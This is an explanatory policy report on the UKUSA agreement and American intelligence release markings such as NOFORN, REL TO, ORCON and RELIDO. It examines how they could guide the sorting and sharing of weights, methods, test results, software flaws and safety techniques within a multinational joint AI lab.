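# Five Eyes release markings as a model for sharing findings inside a joint AI lab

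## What release markings do, and the question a joint AI lab would face

The Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *UKUSA Agreement Release*, from the American signals intelligence agency NSA, describes its origins in the Second World War, when the American army and navy each built up their own exchanges of signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) with the other four countries. A British-American agreement of March 1946, now known as the UKUSA agreement, made the partnership a lasting one. According to NSA, it was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Cooperation has since expanded well beyond signals intelligence. A review of New Zealand's agencies by Michael Cullen and Patsy Reddy, reported by NZ Herald, found that the five countries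 also worked together on border security, immigration, defence and policing.

The Five Eyes governments do not share everything with each other. They sort what they do share with release markings, short labels that list which countries may receive a document or a single paragraph of one. States running a joint AI lab would also need a way to sort its results, which would vary greatly in usefulness and in how much damage they could do in the wrong hands. The Five Eyes labels are an obvious candidate because officials have used them for decades among countries that trust each other a lot but not completely.

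### Secrecy levels and release markings

An American intelligence report usually carries both a secrecy level, which depends on how much harm a leak would do, and a release marking, which shows who may receive the report.

Executive Order 13526, published on govinfo, sets three levels of classification, none of which depends on nationality. An official may label information Top Secret if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe that damage. For Secret, the expected damage is "serious". Confidential is the lowest level.

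Release markings have their own rulebook, which comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the body that coordinates the American agencies. Among the practice examples in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) is a paragraph that opens like this:

> (S//REL TO USA, FVEY)

The parentheses show that the label applies only to the text directly after it, normally one paragraph, so the next paragraph can have a different label. "S" is the secrecy level, Secret. The double slash separates categories of marking. "REL TO" is short for "authorized for release to" and means that the originator, the agency that produced the paragraph, has already cleared it for the recipients listed next. "Release" here means that the recipient gets a copy to keep, not just to see.

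"USA" comes first in every such list, even on an American document. The Defense Security Service's *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls* explains that the code ensures delivery to American readers when a computer system decides automatically who receives the document. "FVEY" stands for the whole Five Eyes, so the writer doesn't have to list the other four countries.

For any country the label leaves out, such as France or Japan, this paragraph is NOFORN, the American term for material that no foreigner may have without the originator's consent. Canada is on the list, but it needs the originator's permission to pass the paragraph to France, as ODNI requires for any further foreign distribution.

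A document's secrecy level and its release marking can vary independently. The Intercept's *SID Using New Classification Markings in Its Reports* (2018) reproduces an internal NSA web page from May 2003 whose header allowed for content up to "TOP SECRET // SI / TK // REL TO USA AUS CAN GBR NZL". ("SI" and "TK" stand for two control systems that restrict access further.) So material at the highest secrecy level could go to all four partners. By contrast, ODNI's manual includes an example of an unclassified paragraph of sensitive police information that no foreign national may receive. The Department of Defense's *Controlled Unclassified Information Markings* (2024), a guide to material that is sensitive but below all three secrecy levels, also has a section on REL TO.

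Britain and Canada have expressed the same restriction with "Eyes Only" and the name of a country, so "UK Eyes Only" keeps a document inside Britain. *"Eyes Only" Security Marking*, a post on the security blog Cryptosmith, notes that people who work with such a marking often call it a caveat, to distinguish it from a classification level.

A finer set of secrecy levels could not replace release markings, because levels are ranked and a person cleared for Top Secret is also cleared for Secret. A release marking specifies a release set, the set of members allowed to see an item, and these sets cannot all be ranked. For example, if one Secret paragraph is releasable to the United States and Australia and another to the United States and Canada, neither is more secret than the other. Raising the second to Top Secret would not keep it from an Australian with a Top Secret clearance, and it would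 shut out Canadians who hold only a Secret clearance.

### What a joint AI lab would produce

In this report, a joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states fund and run together to develop or study advanced AI. Researchers and politicians have proposed several forms of it. One member would normally host the lab's buildings and computers on its soil and under its law. A finding is anything the lab learns or makes, and findings fall into five rough kinds.

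Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. If a member has its own copy, its ministries can use the model on their own machines and its scientists can study its internals, whatever the host later decides. A leak would do great harm, because a thief would get a model that was enormously expensive to train without paying for the training, and could retrain it to drop its refusals. No one could recall the copies. Members can also use a model without holding its weights, by sending questions over a network to a machine the host keeps. This grants them much less, and the host can withdraw it.

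Training methods cover the choice of data, the design of the network, and the many settings and fixes that make a large training run succeed. Members with big data centres and AI companies of their own gain most from them, because a method is of little use to a country that cannot afford to run it. A rival state with enough computers could use a leaked method to build a comparable model without stealing any weights. Methods are also hard to guard, because the important part may fit on two pages or be remembered by a researcher who changes jobs, whereas the weights of a large model take up a great deal of storage.

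Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can, for instance, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a protected network. Every member has a reason to want the results, since a model released in one country can hurt people in all the others, and a government that has not seen the results cannot prepare. The harm that sharing a result could do depends heavily on how much of it is shared. A one-line finding that the model passed a threshold gives an attacker little information except that the model is worth stealing. The full record, with the questions and the model's answers, may amount to a set of instructions. Marking each paragraph separately looks useful here, because the summary and the full record could go to different readers.

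Software flaws found by a model are errors in code that let an outsider read, change or disable something that should be out of reach. The program's maintainer, often a private company outside the lab, benefits first from learning about a flaw, since normally only the maintainer can issue a repair to everyone. Users, who may be in any country, benefit next. But an intelligence service may want the flaw left open to use against a target. Even members who trust each other completely can therefore disagree about whether to have a flaw repaired to protect their hospitals or keep it open for access to a foreign ministry. The danger is greatest before a repair exists, and there is little left to protect once nearly everyone has installed it.

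Safety techniques are ways to make a model behave as its builders intend, or to detect when it does not. Nearly everyone gains from seeing them, quite possibly including states outside the lab, because an accident with a badly controlled model could affect countries other than the one that built it. Much safety work should therefore probably carry no restriction, but two kinds are harder to decide. A detailed account of how a monitor detects misuse can help someone evade it. And a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a member may treat it as a commercial secret even though its partners consider it a safety measure.

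The kinds of findings overlap in practice. A single experiment might show that a model can break into networks, uncover a dozen real flaws and rely on a new training method. If the lab gave the whole write-up one label, only people allowed to see the most sensitive part could read the rest.

### Two simple policies and what they cost

A lab could avoid this sorting by sharing every finding with every member, or by letting the host keep everything. In American terms, every finding would be marked REL TO the full membership under the first policy and NOFORN under the second. Both policies are easy to administer, and no official would have to judge anything.

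Full sharing is attractive because no member can suspect the others of hiding something, but it obviously exposes each finding to more potential leaks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four members each have a 1 per cent chance a year of losing a given finding to a spy or a careless employee, that a fifth has a 10 per cent chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the five loses it is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5 per cent. Without the fifth member, it drops to about 3.9 per cent. Most of the risk comes from one member, but under a policy of sending everything to everyone, the lab cannot withhold anything from that member, even the weights.

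Automatically sharing each member's findings with all the others also has a less visible cost, which arises before any leak. For each finding, a government will compare the benefit of contributing it with the harm its least trusted partner could do with it, and will withhold the finding if the harm looks greater. The pool may then be open to every member but contain little that anyone was worried about losing.

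Keeping everything with the host removes the exposure, or at least makes it depend on only one country's security. But the other members would be funding work they cannot see. They could not fix their own systems when the lab found flaws that affected them. They would also have to take the host's word about what the models can do, which is a lot to ask when the technology may affect their own security.

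New Zealand's place in the Five Eyes gives some idea of what a small member would lose. The GCSB, its signals intelligence agency, says it is too small to collect intelligence on every threat to the country. DPMC, the prime minister's department, says partners supply technology, skills and expertise as well as information. Cullen and Reddy, as NZ Herald reported, said that the country's Security Intelligence Service received 170 reports from foreign partners for every one it gave them. This is a crude measure, since a routine notice counts as much as a warning of an attack, and one good report from New Zealand may be worth many of those it receives. Still, with a ratio that lopsided, a small country seems very unlikely to get anything similar by working alone. A lab that kept everything with its host would offer such a country no comparable reason to join.

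American rules encourage release without requiring it. ODNI's *ICD 403*, the directive on giving intelligence to foreign governments, tells agencies to keep restrictive markings "to the minimum necessary" and to write reports at a level that partners can receive. Its stated reason is that release can support American national security and foreign policy. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, the guidance on how to apply the labels, encourages officials who hold a report to seek wider release when they can identify a benefit to the United States. Because the system justifies sharing by self-interest, it is more relevant to a lab whose members would also be looking after their own interests.

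Under graded sharing, someone has to choose a release set for each finding, and the other members have to accept the results often enough to stay in the lab. In a lab of five members, the originator always sees its own work and each of the other four can be included or excluded, so each finding has 2⁴ = 16 possible release sets. With ten members there are 512. The two simple policies avoid this choice by fixing the answer in advance.

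That may be harder in a lab than among intelligence agencies. When the United States gives Canada a report on a third country's navy, it usually loses little. But when a lab partner shares a training method, the other partners' companies can use it to take customers from the originator's companies. The originator can therefore leave a partner out because a finding is dangerous or because it is valuable, and a label such as "REL TO USA, AUS" does not show which reason applied to Canada. If Canada does not know the finding exists, it cannot object to being left out.

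The fairly narrow question here is whether the Five Eyes record shows that markings on individual items can control who sees what when the members are both allies and competitors.

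## The UKUSA agreement: share by default, and ask before telling outsiders

Britain and the United States signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946 and kept its text secret until 2010. The parties were the two boards that supervised signals intelligence in London and Washington. In October 1956 officials from NSA and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, informally agreed on a revised version, which appears in NSA's *New UKUSA Agreement* (1955). They amended the old agreement as little as they could instead of negotiating a new one, so the 1956 wording is a fair guide to the original. A draft from just after the war, NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), has nearly the same headings in the same order.

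### What the two sides exchanged

The agreement covered only communications intelligence, meaning the interception and study of foreign messages. Each side promised to share the products of six kinds of work with the other: collecting raw traffic (unprocessed intercepted messages), acquiring communications documents and equipment, studying traffic patterns, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and finding out how foreign communications were organised.

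The appendices in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) set out how each side would keep this promise. Each side had to send the other copies of all its raw traffic promptly, without waiting for a request. It also had to send its finished intelligence, even if it thought the other side was producing the same thing. A decrypted message counted as finished once the agency had translated it into English. Each side could also request messages that the other had decrypted but not translated, and the other had to supply them unless this was unduly inconvenient.

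Britain and the United States also had to keep each other informed, in detail, of how they broke codes and of the files and machines they used. On request, each would try to supply the other with a copy of a machine as a gift, loan, sale or rental. Even if one agency could use somebody's patented device for free, its partner might have to pay royalties.

At a joint meeting on 1 November 1945, according to minutes released by NSA, a Lieutenant Connarton asked whether the agreement's definition of communications intelligence should explicitly mention collection. Two of those present thought it should, so that officials who used the agreement without having helped draft it would have no doubt about its scope. Sir Edward Travis, the head of British codebreaking, considered the word unnecessary but did not object to it, according to NSA's second copy of the minutes.

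### Two ways to hold something back

Under the agreement, a party that wanted to withhold a product had to ask for an exclusion and get the other party's consent. To withhold a method, it only had to give the other party notice that its own "special interests" required this. The notice had to describe what was being withheld in enough detail to convey its significance, but the withholding party decided how much detail was enough. Both parties said they intended to keep both kinds of exception to "the absolute minimum".

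Suppose Britain had built a new machine and was using it to read an embassy's telegrams. Britain would need American consent to withhold the telegrams from Washington, but it could withhold the machine's design as long as it told the Americans that it had a new device for a certain type of cipher and would not explain how the device worked.

The stronger protection for methods makes some sense, because a telegram is useful for a while, whereas a method may work on many targets and could reveal weaknesses in the owner's own codes. The notice rule also meant that the partner would at least know something was being withheld, and could then complain, offer a trade or start its own research.

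### Dealing with outsiders

The agreement's clauses on outsiders began by barring each party from dealing with a third party on any matter of communications intelligence except on agreed terms. They also barred each party from telling a third party that the agreement existed. The 1946 version allowed no exceptions to this second ban, but the 1956 version allowed them if both parties agreed.

A party that wanted to work with an outsider such as Norway first had to ask the other party, and it could not proceed until both agreed that the idea was advisable. It could then carry out the plan however it thought best, without disclosing exactly which channels it used, but it had to make the results available to the other party. So Britain could veto an American approach to Norway, but it also stood to gain from one that it approved.

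A separate appendix on third parties required the two boards to approve outside recipients jointly, and the main text did not list what an outsider could receive. Papers released by NSA give some idea of how this worked in a 1953 case. The American board informed the British board of its principles for working with the units of another country, whose name remains blacked out, and the director of NSA was to consult his British counterpart on technical problems. The Americans issued new equipment to those units only on loan. A lender can ask for a radio receiver back, but this would not work for a document or model weights that had been copied.

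These clauses go further than what officials now usually call the third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing shared information outside the exchange without the originator's consent. The UKUSA ban also covered a party's dealings with outsiders over its own work. The narrower rule was already familiar from military exchanges. A 1950 memo by the American codebreaker William Friedman had an attachment listing the conditions on which the American military released classified information to foreign governments. The first was that the recipient would not release it to a third government. In an agreement on military information from the same year, published by the U.S. State Department, the British and American chiefs of staff extended their safeguards to information they developed jointly with a third nation. A lab would need a similar provision because many of its findings would have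 more than one originator.

Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reproduces two later wordings of the rule, both from a British-American security agreement of 1961. In an exchange of letters, the recipient promises not to release information to a third government without the "approval" of the government that supplied it. An annex requires "prior consent" instead, which rules out asking afterwards. Both wordings also allow the recipient to use the information only for the purpose for which it was supplied, and the letter adds a promise to respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Both refer only to a third government, but Privacy International notes that some governments have also applied the rule to their own oversight bodies.

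### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

The other Commonwealth countries were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. The British board had to keep the American board informed of its arrangements with them. The American board could make arrangements with them only through the British board or with its approval, except that for Canada it only had to hear the British board's views first. Any Commonwealth agency that took part had to accept the rules on outsiders, security and commercial use.

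Canada entered first. It had asked for access to American material in September 1946. According to minutes released by NSA, a Canadian representative, Mr Crean, later told the Americans that Canada wanted to feel free to ask for their decrypts, as it already did with London, which was sending it translations of French diplomatic messages. He also thought Canada could give the United States any of its own material without a supporting agreement. The Americans apparently cared more about a formal agreement than he did, and Canada did not formally enter until 1948.

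Australia and New Zealand waited until the mid-1950s. In 1955 the two boards revised the appendix on Commonwealth countries, apparently with little dispute. According to NSA's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), the State Department asked for one change to the American reply, and no other member of the American board objected. The new appendix named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the only "UKUSA-collaborating Commonwealth countries". All three had formally assured the British board that they would follow the rules, and Britain would continue collaborating with them only if they did.

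The collaborating countries had lower standing than Britain. Neither founding party could pass the other's reports to a collaborating country without the originator's consent, unless the two had agreed otherwise. Technical material went to a collaborating country only if the director of GCHQ or NSA judged it relevant to that country's tasks. The agency that had produced the material could then add its own restrictions.

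Australia and New Zealand had even less independence than Canada, because they worked through a joint centre in Melbourne that was under British technical control. Its staff were British, Australian and New Zealander. GCHQ had to notify NSA before the centre took on a new task, and NSA decided which of its tasks were suitable for direct collaboration. In special circumstances, NSA or the centre could withhold material from the other at its own discretion, and the appendix did not require it to give notice. Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time* calls the three countries "junior partners", which seems fair for this period.

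The split between Second and Third Parties grew out of these arrangements. The 1956 text defined third parties as everyone outside the United States and the Commonwealth. A Commonwealth country like India was presumably not a third party, but it was not a collaborator either. The British board would not seek an arrangement with such a country without first hearing American views. In later American usage, the other four Five Eyes countries were Second Parties and any other partner country was a Third Party. *UKUSA Agreement*, an online encyclopedia article, lists Norway (1952), Denmark (1954) and West Germany (1955) among the early Third Parties. These countries could receive intelligence through particular arrangements, but they were not entitled to the routine exchange.

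### Do the five share everything?

Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes the agreement as a deal to share "nearly every single piece of radio intercept material". As evidence, it quotes the 1946 promise that each party would make all its communications intelligence available without request. The quotation leaves out the start of the sentence, "Except as restricted", which refers to the exception for products. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of 1946 and 1948 Appendices* shows that the two sides kept this exception when they rewrote the appendices.

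The agreement also let each side withhold how and where it had collected its raw traffic. Background material from outside communications intelligence, such as an agent's report, was routinely exchanged only if it bore directly on foreign communications, and even then its source could stay secret. The holder could refuse a request for any other background material, and could grant one only if the ministry that had supplied the material did not object. The definition of foreign communications excluded those of the United States and the Commonwealth, so they fell outside the exchange. Leaving them out was not the same as promising never to intercept them, though Newsday also describes the agreement as a deal not to spy on one another.

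The popular claim is therefore about right for raw intercepts passing between Britain and the United States. It is too strong for the five countries as a group, because the other three received technical material selected for their tasks. The claim also can't be tested very far beyond this period, because the rules don't record how often officials used the exceptions, and Privacy International had still not seen the current agreement when it wrote in 2018.

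### What the default depended on

A government that sends its secrets abroad without being asked relies on the recipient to handle them properly, so the 1946 appendices contained common security rules. Each side could write its own regulations but had to show them to the other before issuing them. NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953) confirms that by March 1953 the common principles were an explicit minimum for both sides. A parallel text in NSA papers, revised eight days later, applied the same minimum to the American board and a body called CRC, apparently its Canadian counterpart.

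The two sides also used the same labels. The code word CREAM marked intelligence from decrypted messages, which was Top Secret, and IVORY marked intelligence from traffic patterns, which was Secret. Officers in London and Washington could see from a page's label that the same handling rules applied. The duty to keep the information secret had no time limit and continued even if a newspaper published it.

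Before anyone could see the material, officials had to "indoctrinate" them, which meant explaining the source and making sure that their work required access. Staff assigned to signals intelligence had to pass a special security enquiry. So did recipients elsewhere in government, except for categories and individuals that both boards agreed to exempt. Each board kept a complete list of its own indoctrinated people and told the other which offices received the material and roughly how many people that involved. The appendix set no standard for the enquiry, so each country largely had to trust the other's vetting.

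The British board could deal with American agencies only through the American board or with its approval, and the same applied in reverse. This made the flow of information easier to follow. Keeping track of it was a practical problem in early 1946, because British agencies had been supplying CREAM material to the FBI. Minutes released by NSA contain a proposal that the American board receive complete information about this material.

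The two sides divided the work loosely. They tried to remove unwanted duplication and suggested new tasks to each other, but each still chose work that suited its own needs. A version of the codebreaking appendix in force from 1955 described giving one side sole responsibility for major tasks as "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. Some overlap probably helped, since an agency working on the same target could notice if its partner's reports were suspiciously thin.

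Liaison officers provided a more direct check. Each country posted a senior officer to the other, and liaison officers normally had unrestricted access to the sections that produced communications intelligence. The 1946 version excluded sections that held general background files from this access, while the 1956 version excluded any part containing information not open to exchange.

The 1946 agreement built on wartime collaboration. In October 1945, according to minutes released by NSA, Travis reviewed the history of that collaboration for American officials. He expected work on one target, whose name is redacted in the released copy, to be slow at best, but thought that continued full collaboration would help considerably. The officials negotiating the agreement could judge their partner by how it had handled shared secrets during the war.

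### What a joint AI lab could copy

The notice rule is the most useful part for a lab, because members cannot object to being left out of findings they have never heard of. A lab could treat test results and discovered software flaws as products, which a member may withhold only if the others agree. It could treat training methods as methods, which a member may withhold after notifying the others.

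Giving notice can reveal part of the secret, though. If a member announced that it was withholding a way to train a model on a tenth of the usual data, its partners' companies would know that such a method existed and start looking for it. A vaguer notice would protect the secret but give the partners little information. The UKUSA rule lets the withholding party decide how specific to be, so it works only if that party is reasonably honest. A lab might do better to have a small group of cleared reviewers see the finding and decide whether the notice describes it adequately.

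The consent rule for products is harder to transfer, because UKUSA had only two full parties. The party that had to consent to withholding a product was always the one that would not receive it. In a lab of five, suppose the United States wants to keep knowledge of a software flaw from New Zealand. If New Zealand must consent, it needs to know at least roughly what it is giving up. If the other three members decide, they can outvote New Zealand whenever they like. Britain and the United States never had to settle this in the agreement, because they brought in the other three countries on lesser terms. A lab could do the same, but a country paying a fifth of the costs may not accept it.

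Members could adopt common labels, minimum security rules, lists of cleared people and resident liaison officers fairly quickly. A liaison officer from each member, working inside the host's building with access to the training records, would make a promise of default sharing much easier to believe. Members could also write common procedures for vetting staff within months, but finding out whether each member's vetting works would take longer.

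A joint AI lab would probably have to change UKUSA's clause on commercial use, which barred the parties from giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially unless the other party had received notice and consented. That rule suited decrypted telegrams, but companies may be the main users of a training method, and a member that could not give them the method might have little reason to want it. The royalty provision and the 1961 promise to respect trade secrets are more suitable models because both assume that the parties will share information that has a commercial owner.

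Keeping the agreement itself secret would be impractical for a lab that needs public money and thousands of staff. The ban on separate dealings with outsiders would also be a burden, since a member might need its partners' consent before working with Japan on AI safety, even if it used only its own results. The 1961 version of the third-party rule is less restrictive because it covers only information that a member has received from a partner, and it still protects the originator.

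A joint lab would find it hardest to copy the habit of sending everything without being asked. Britain and the United States had that habit in 1946 because they had already shared intelligence against a common enemy, and even they took until the mid-1950s to define Australia's and New Zealand's place in the exchange. Lab members without comparable experience could start by sharing less by default, perhaps only test results and safety techniques, and share more as they see how their partners treat what they receive.

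## How the American markings work: NOFORN, REL TO, ORCON and the rest

The UKUSA agreement set rules for whole classes of material, such as raw traffic or codebreaking methods. American officials now also decide which countries may receive each item, and record the decision in a release marking. Whoever writes a report usually types the marking, but ODNI allows only the head of an intelligence agency, the agency's senior disclosure official and its disclosure officers to make the decision.

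These officials can approve disclosure as well as release. Disclosure means showing or describing the information without leaving a copy. Approval for release includes approval for disclosure to the same audience.

### The rulebooks and their versions

Most of the rules come from three documents. ODNI's markings manual lists every authorised label and explains how to write it. ICPG 710.2/403.5, a shorter ODNI guidance document, explains what the release markings mean and who may change them. Both cover only intelligence. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a separate manual, DoDM 5200.01 Volume 2, for marking its classified information.

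The defence manual is the easiest to check. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries as recent as July 2026 and still includes the February 2012 edition, last amended on 28 July 2020. The department amended the manual's other two volumes in January 2025, but not this one.

The latest public edition of the intelligence manual took effect on 31 December 2016, and ODNI released it in July 2021 under the Freedom of Information Act. Since ODNI revises the manual at least once a year, newer editions almost certainly exist and some details may have changed. The shorter guidance must date from after January 2012, because it cites a document from that month. The 2016 manual treats the guidance as current, but it is less certain that the guidance still applies in 2026.

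### NOFORN

NOFORN is the most restrictive release marking. Unless the originator consents, it bans sharing information with foreign governments, international organisations or coalition partners, whether in documents or in conversation. The Defense Security Service also lists immigrant aliens among those excluded, so the rule covers foreign citizens living in the United States.

The agency that produced the information applies NOFORN, using criteria that ODNI sets out separately. The agency must apply it to some material. For example, ODNI requires the label on Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear information, unless the United States has a sharing agreement under the Atomic Energy Act. Outside intelligence, the Defense Security Service recognises only two uses of NOFORN in the Department of Defense, one for information about the propulsion of nuclear-powered ships and the other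 for a document on national disclosure policy.

NOFORN can also protect another country's secret. If Britain gives the United States a report and forbids further sharing, an American analyst who uses the British material has to mark it NOFORN, which keeps it from Canada even though the objection was Britain's. An analyst who finds foreign material with no release marking must also treat it as NOFORN until the originating agency or the country that supplied it agrees to release it.

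The originator can later agree to share material it marked NOFORN. If it clears a paragraph for Australia, for example, a disclosure official may change the marking to "REL TO USA, AUS". According to ODNI, the official must make the change before the paragraph leaves the American government and must keep a version with the original marking.

### REL TO

An agency marks a document REL TO after an authorised official decides that particular countries may receive it. The decision may follow from a standing arrangement, such as a routine exchange with Britain, or cover a single report.

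The country list starts with "USA", followed by the other three-letter country codes in alphabetical order and then four-letter codes for groups such as NATO. FVEY covers all of the Five Eyes, and other codes cover smaller groups within it. ACGU ("Four Eyes") leaves out New Zealand, and TEYE ("Three Eyes") covers even fewer countries. These codes make it as easy for a writer to leave out one or two of the closest partners as to include them all.

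The originator must normally consent before a country is added to the list. A disclosure official then changes the label, as with NOFORN.

A drawback of REL TO is that the list shows each recipient which other countries may receive the report. Japanese readers of a report marked "REL TO USA, GBR, JPN" can see that Britain may have it too. According to *New Release Caveat on the Way* (2005), an article in NSA's internal newsletter SIDtoday, the Department of Defense wanted REL TO lists on everything that could go abroad. NSA had tried several times to add them to its reports but had never fully managed it, because the lists would have revealed its various foreign relationships.

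Officials can reduce this problem by re-marking a report before it goes abroad, so that each partner's copy lists only that partner and the United States. ODNI says the timing rule is meant to protect American intelligence relationships. Separate copies are more work, though, and someone has to track which countries received which version.

Some American reports have an older label, such as "USA/GBR EYES ONLY", which also lists the permitted countries. By 2016 only NSA could still apply it, under an ODNI waiver that was to last until NSA retired its old computer systems. Anyone who reused a passage with this label had to change the label to REL TO.

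### ORCON, alone and with REL TO

ORCON is short for "originator controlled". The label's full name is "Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator", where "extraction" means using a passage in another document. A recipient has to ask the originator before forwarding an ORCON report or quoting from it in a new one.

The originator applies the ORCON label, and only the originator can give the permission it requires. Unlike NOFORN and REL TO, ORCON doesn't depend on nationality. If the CIA sends an ORCON report to the State Department, an official there needs the CIA's permission to forward it to the Treasury, even though everyone involved is American. A variant called ORCON-USGOV relaxes this requirement for sharing within the American government.

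ORCON and REL TO often make sense together, as in this paragraph label:

> (S//OC/REL TO USA, GBR)

"OC" is short for ORCON. According to ODNI, combining it with a marking that allows release to Britain means that the originator has decided to include Britain in the original distribution and must approve any further distribution in advance.

Suppose the CIA sends this paragraph to the State Department and to GCHQ in Britain. A State Department official then wants to give it to a British diplomat in Washington. REL TO alone would not prevent this, because it only restricts release to countries outside the list, and Britain is on it. With ORCON added, the official must first ask the CIA, because the diplomat wasn't part of the original distribution. GCHQ would also have to ask the CIA before forwarding the paragraph to the British police.

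The combination suits an agency that trusts a particular office abroad but wants to keep track of the information. However, someone at the CIA has to answer every request, and the British police may need an answer that afternoon. The originator also learns something from each request about what the recipient is working on.

### RELIDO

With RELIDO ("releasable by information disclosure official"), the originator leaves the choice of countries to a disclosure official. A foreign partner gets nothing until the official decides, but the official can decide without going back to the originator.

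SIDtoday's 2005 article presented RELIDO as a possible solution to NSA's problems with country lists, since the label doesn't mention any country. At the time, if a partner needed a signals intelligence report it had not originally received, staff asked a designated disclosure official who had the authority to allow further distribution. According to SIDtoday, disclosure officers elsewhere in the Department of Defense did not have that authority.

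An originator can also combine RELIDO with REL TO. In a paragraph marked "REL TO USA, GBR/RELIDO", the originator has already approved release to Britain, and a disclosure official may add Australia without consulting the originator. Without RELIDO, the official would need the originator's consent.

ODNI strongly encourages using RELIDO because it makes decisions faster. The risk is that the disclosure official may know less than the originator about how a leak could harm the source. A sentence about a meeting may look harmless to someone who doesn't know that only four people attended. ORCON reduces this risk because the originator considers each request, but it is slower.

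### DISPLAY ONLY

DISPLAY ONLY lets listed countries see or hear the information but not keep a paper or electronic copy. The originator applies the marking and must consent before anyone shows the information to another country.

For example, an originator could mark a paragraph "REL TO USA, GBR/DISPLAY ONLY JPN". British officials would receive the text, while Japanese officials could read it on a screen in a briefing room. The originator adds a standard warning that readers may not reuse any of the content in other products.

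DISPLAY ONLY works best for material that is useful only in full detail. After the briefing, a Japanese official will probably remember that a ship sails on Tuesday, so withholding the document achieves little, but the same official could not memorise several hundred radio frequencies.

### What happens when there is no release marking

In the mid-2000s, American agencies disagreed about what a missing release marking meant. SIDtoday noted in 2005 that the Department of Defense treated all classified material as NOFORN unless it had a REL TO marking. NSA had nearly the opposite rule for its own reports. According to SIDtoday's *The Basics of 'REL TO'* (2006), signals intelligence with neither NOFORN nor REL TO was automatically releasable to Second Parties. The NSA rule came from security regulations issued in 1999.

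The automatic permission covered only signals intelligence and related information. A paragraph about a ship's movements could go to Australia if it came from an intercept and was labeled "S//SI" ("SI" means signals intelligence). A paragraph about the same ship marked only "S", perhaps from a diplomat's report, could not go to any foreign partner. The newsletter also listed TK, which comes from collection systems such as satellites, and HCS, which comes from human sources, as material that could not be shared abroad without a release marking.

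The automatic rule did not apply to Third Parties. A signals intelligence report needed a REL TO marking, a special label for intelligence exchanges or a decision by a disclosure official before NSA could give it to them.

NSA also built the Five Eyes default into its software. Its email labelling tool assumed that all five countries could see a message. This reminded staff to encrypt classified information not cleared for all five before sending it over NSA's internal network, presumably because people from partner agencies could use the network too. Signals intelligence agencies had kept the UKUSA agreement's habit of automatic exchange, but the rest of the American government had not adopted it.

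ODNI later set defaults for all the intelligence agencies. They depend mainly on whether someone created the information before or after 28 June 2010.

| Classified information without a release marking | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| Created before 28 June 2010 | NOFORN |
| Created on or after that date, with no other restriction | RELIDO |
| Created on or after that date, with another restriction such as ORCON | NOFORN |
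| Supplied by a foreign government | NOFORN |

"Other restriction" is a technical term here. It includes ORCON and the labels for nuclear information and for special access programmes, which limit information to a named group of people. It does not include the "SI" label for signals intelligence, so a paragraph from 2015 marked only "S//SI" is RELIDO by default.

Specific guidance from the originating agency overrides the defaults. The defaults matter most when an analyst reuses older or raw material, because ODNI requires an explicit release marking on finished analysis that an agency circulates outside the agency. For other information, the terms on which the agency supplied it take precedence, and the defaults apply only if nobody knows those terms.

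Suppose an analyst today quotes an unmarked NSA report from 2006. When NSA wrote the report, its staff could send it to Australia without asking anyone. In the new report, the analyst must mark the quoted passage NOFORN unless NSA guidance allows its release. Australian officials might therefore be unable to read a passage in the new report that their government has had on file for years.

Each default fails differently when people forget a label. Under NSA's old rule, an analyst who forgot to type "NOFORN" could send a secret abroad. If the default is NOFORN, an analyst who forgets to add a country list withholds something a partner may need, and the partner probably won't find out. RELIDO is a compromise in which an official has to review an unlabeled item before it can be shared, which works as long as there are enough officials to do the reviews.

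Even unclassified material can't automatically be shared. SIDtoday warned staff in 2006 that unclassified government information still needed approval before public release, and that they could not assume foreign partners were allowed to have material marked "For Official Use Only". ODNI permits release markings on unclassified intelligence but doesn't require them.

### From paragraphs to whole documents

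In a classified American document, every paragraph, title, table, chart and bullet point needs its own label. The manual calls each labelled piece a portion. ODNI tells writers to keep restricted and unrestricted information in separate portions as far as possible. Writers can't replace the individual labels with a general notice that every paragraph is Secret unless marked otherwise.

Some material is exempt because it would be hard to label piece by piece, such as complex engineering diagrams and raw data. The 2016 manual waived portion markings for this material until June 2017. But writers may not use a document without portion markings as a source for new classified documents, because they would not know which restrictions to copy.

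Each page also has a banner, the line at the top and bottom that gives the overall marking. For a whole document, the author uses the highest secrecy level and the most restrictive release marking of any portion. If all the portions are REL TO but their lists differ, the banner includes only the countries on every list.

Here is an invented report about a ship, with three paragraphs and three lists.

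| Portion | Marking | Australia | Canada | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ship's route | (S//REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Its cargo | (S//REL TO USA, CAN, GBR, NZL) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The buyer | (TS//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whole report | TOP SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR | No | No | Yes | No |

Only Britain can receive the whole report. Canada may see everything about the route and the cargo, but it cannot receive the full document because of the third paragraph. Since each paragraph has its own label, an American official can still put the first two in a separate document for Canada.

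If the originator removes Britain from the third paragraph's list, leaving only "USA, AUS", no foreign country appears in all three lists, and ODNI requires the banner TOP SECRET//NOFORN. The third paragraph is still releasable to Australia, and each of the others to at least two of the four partners, but no partner can have the whole report.

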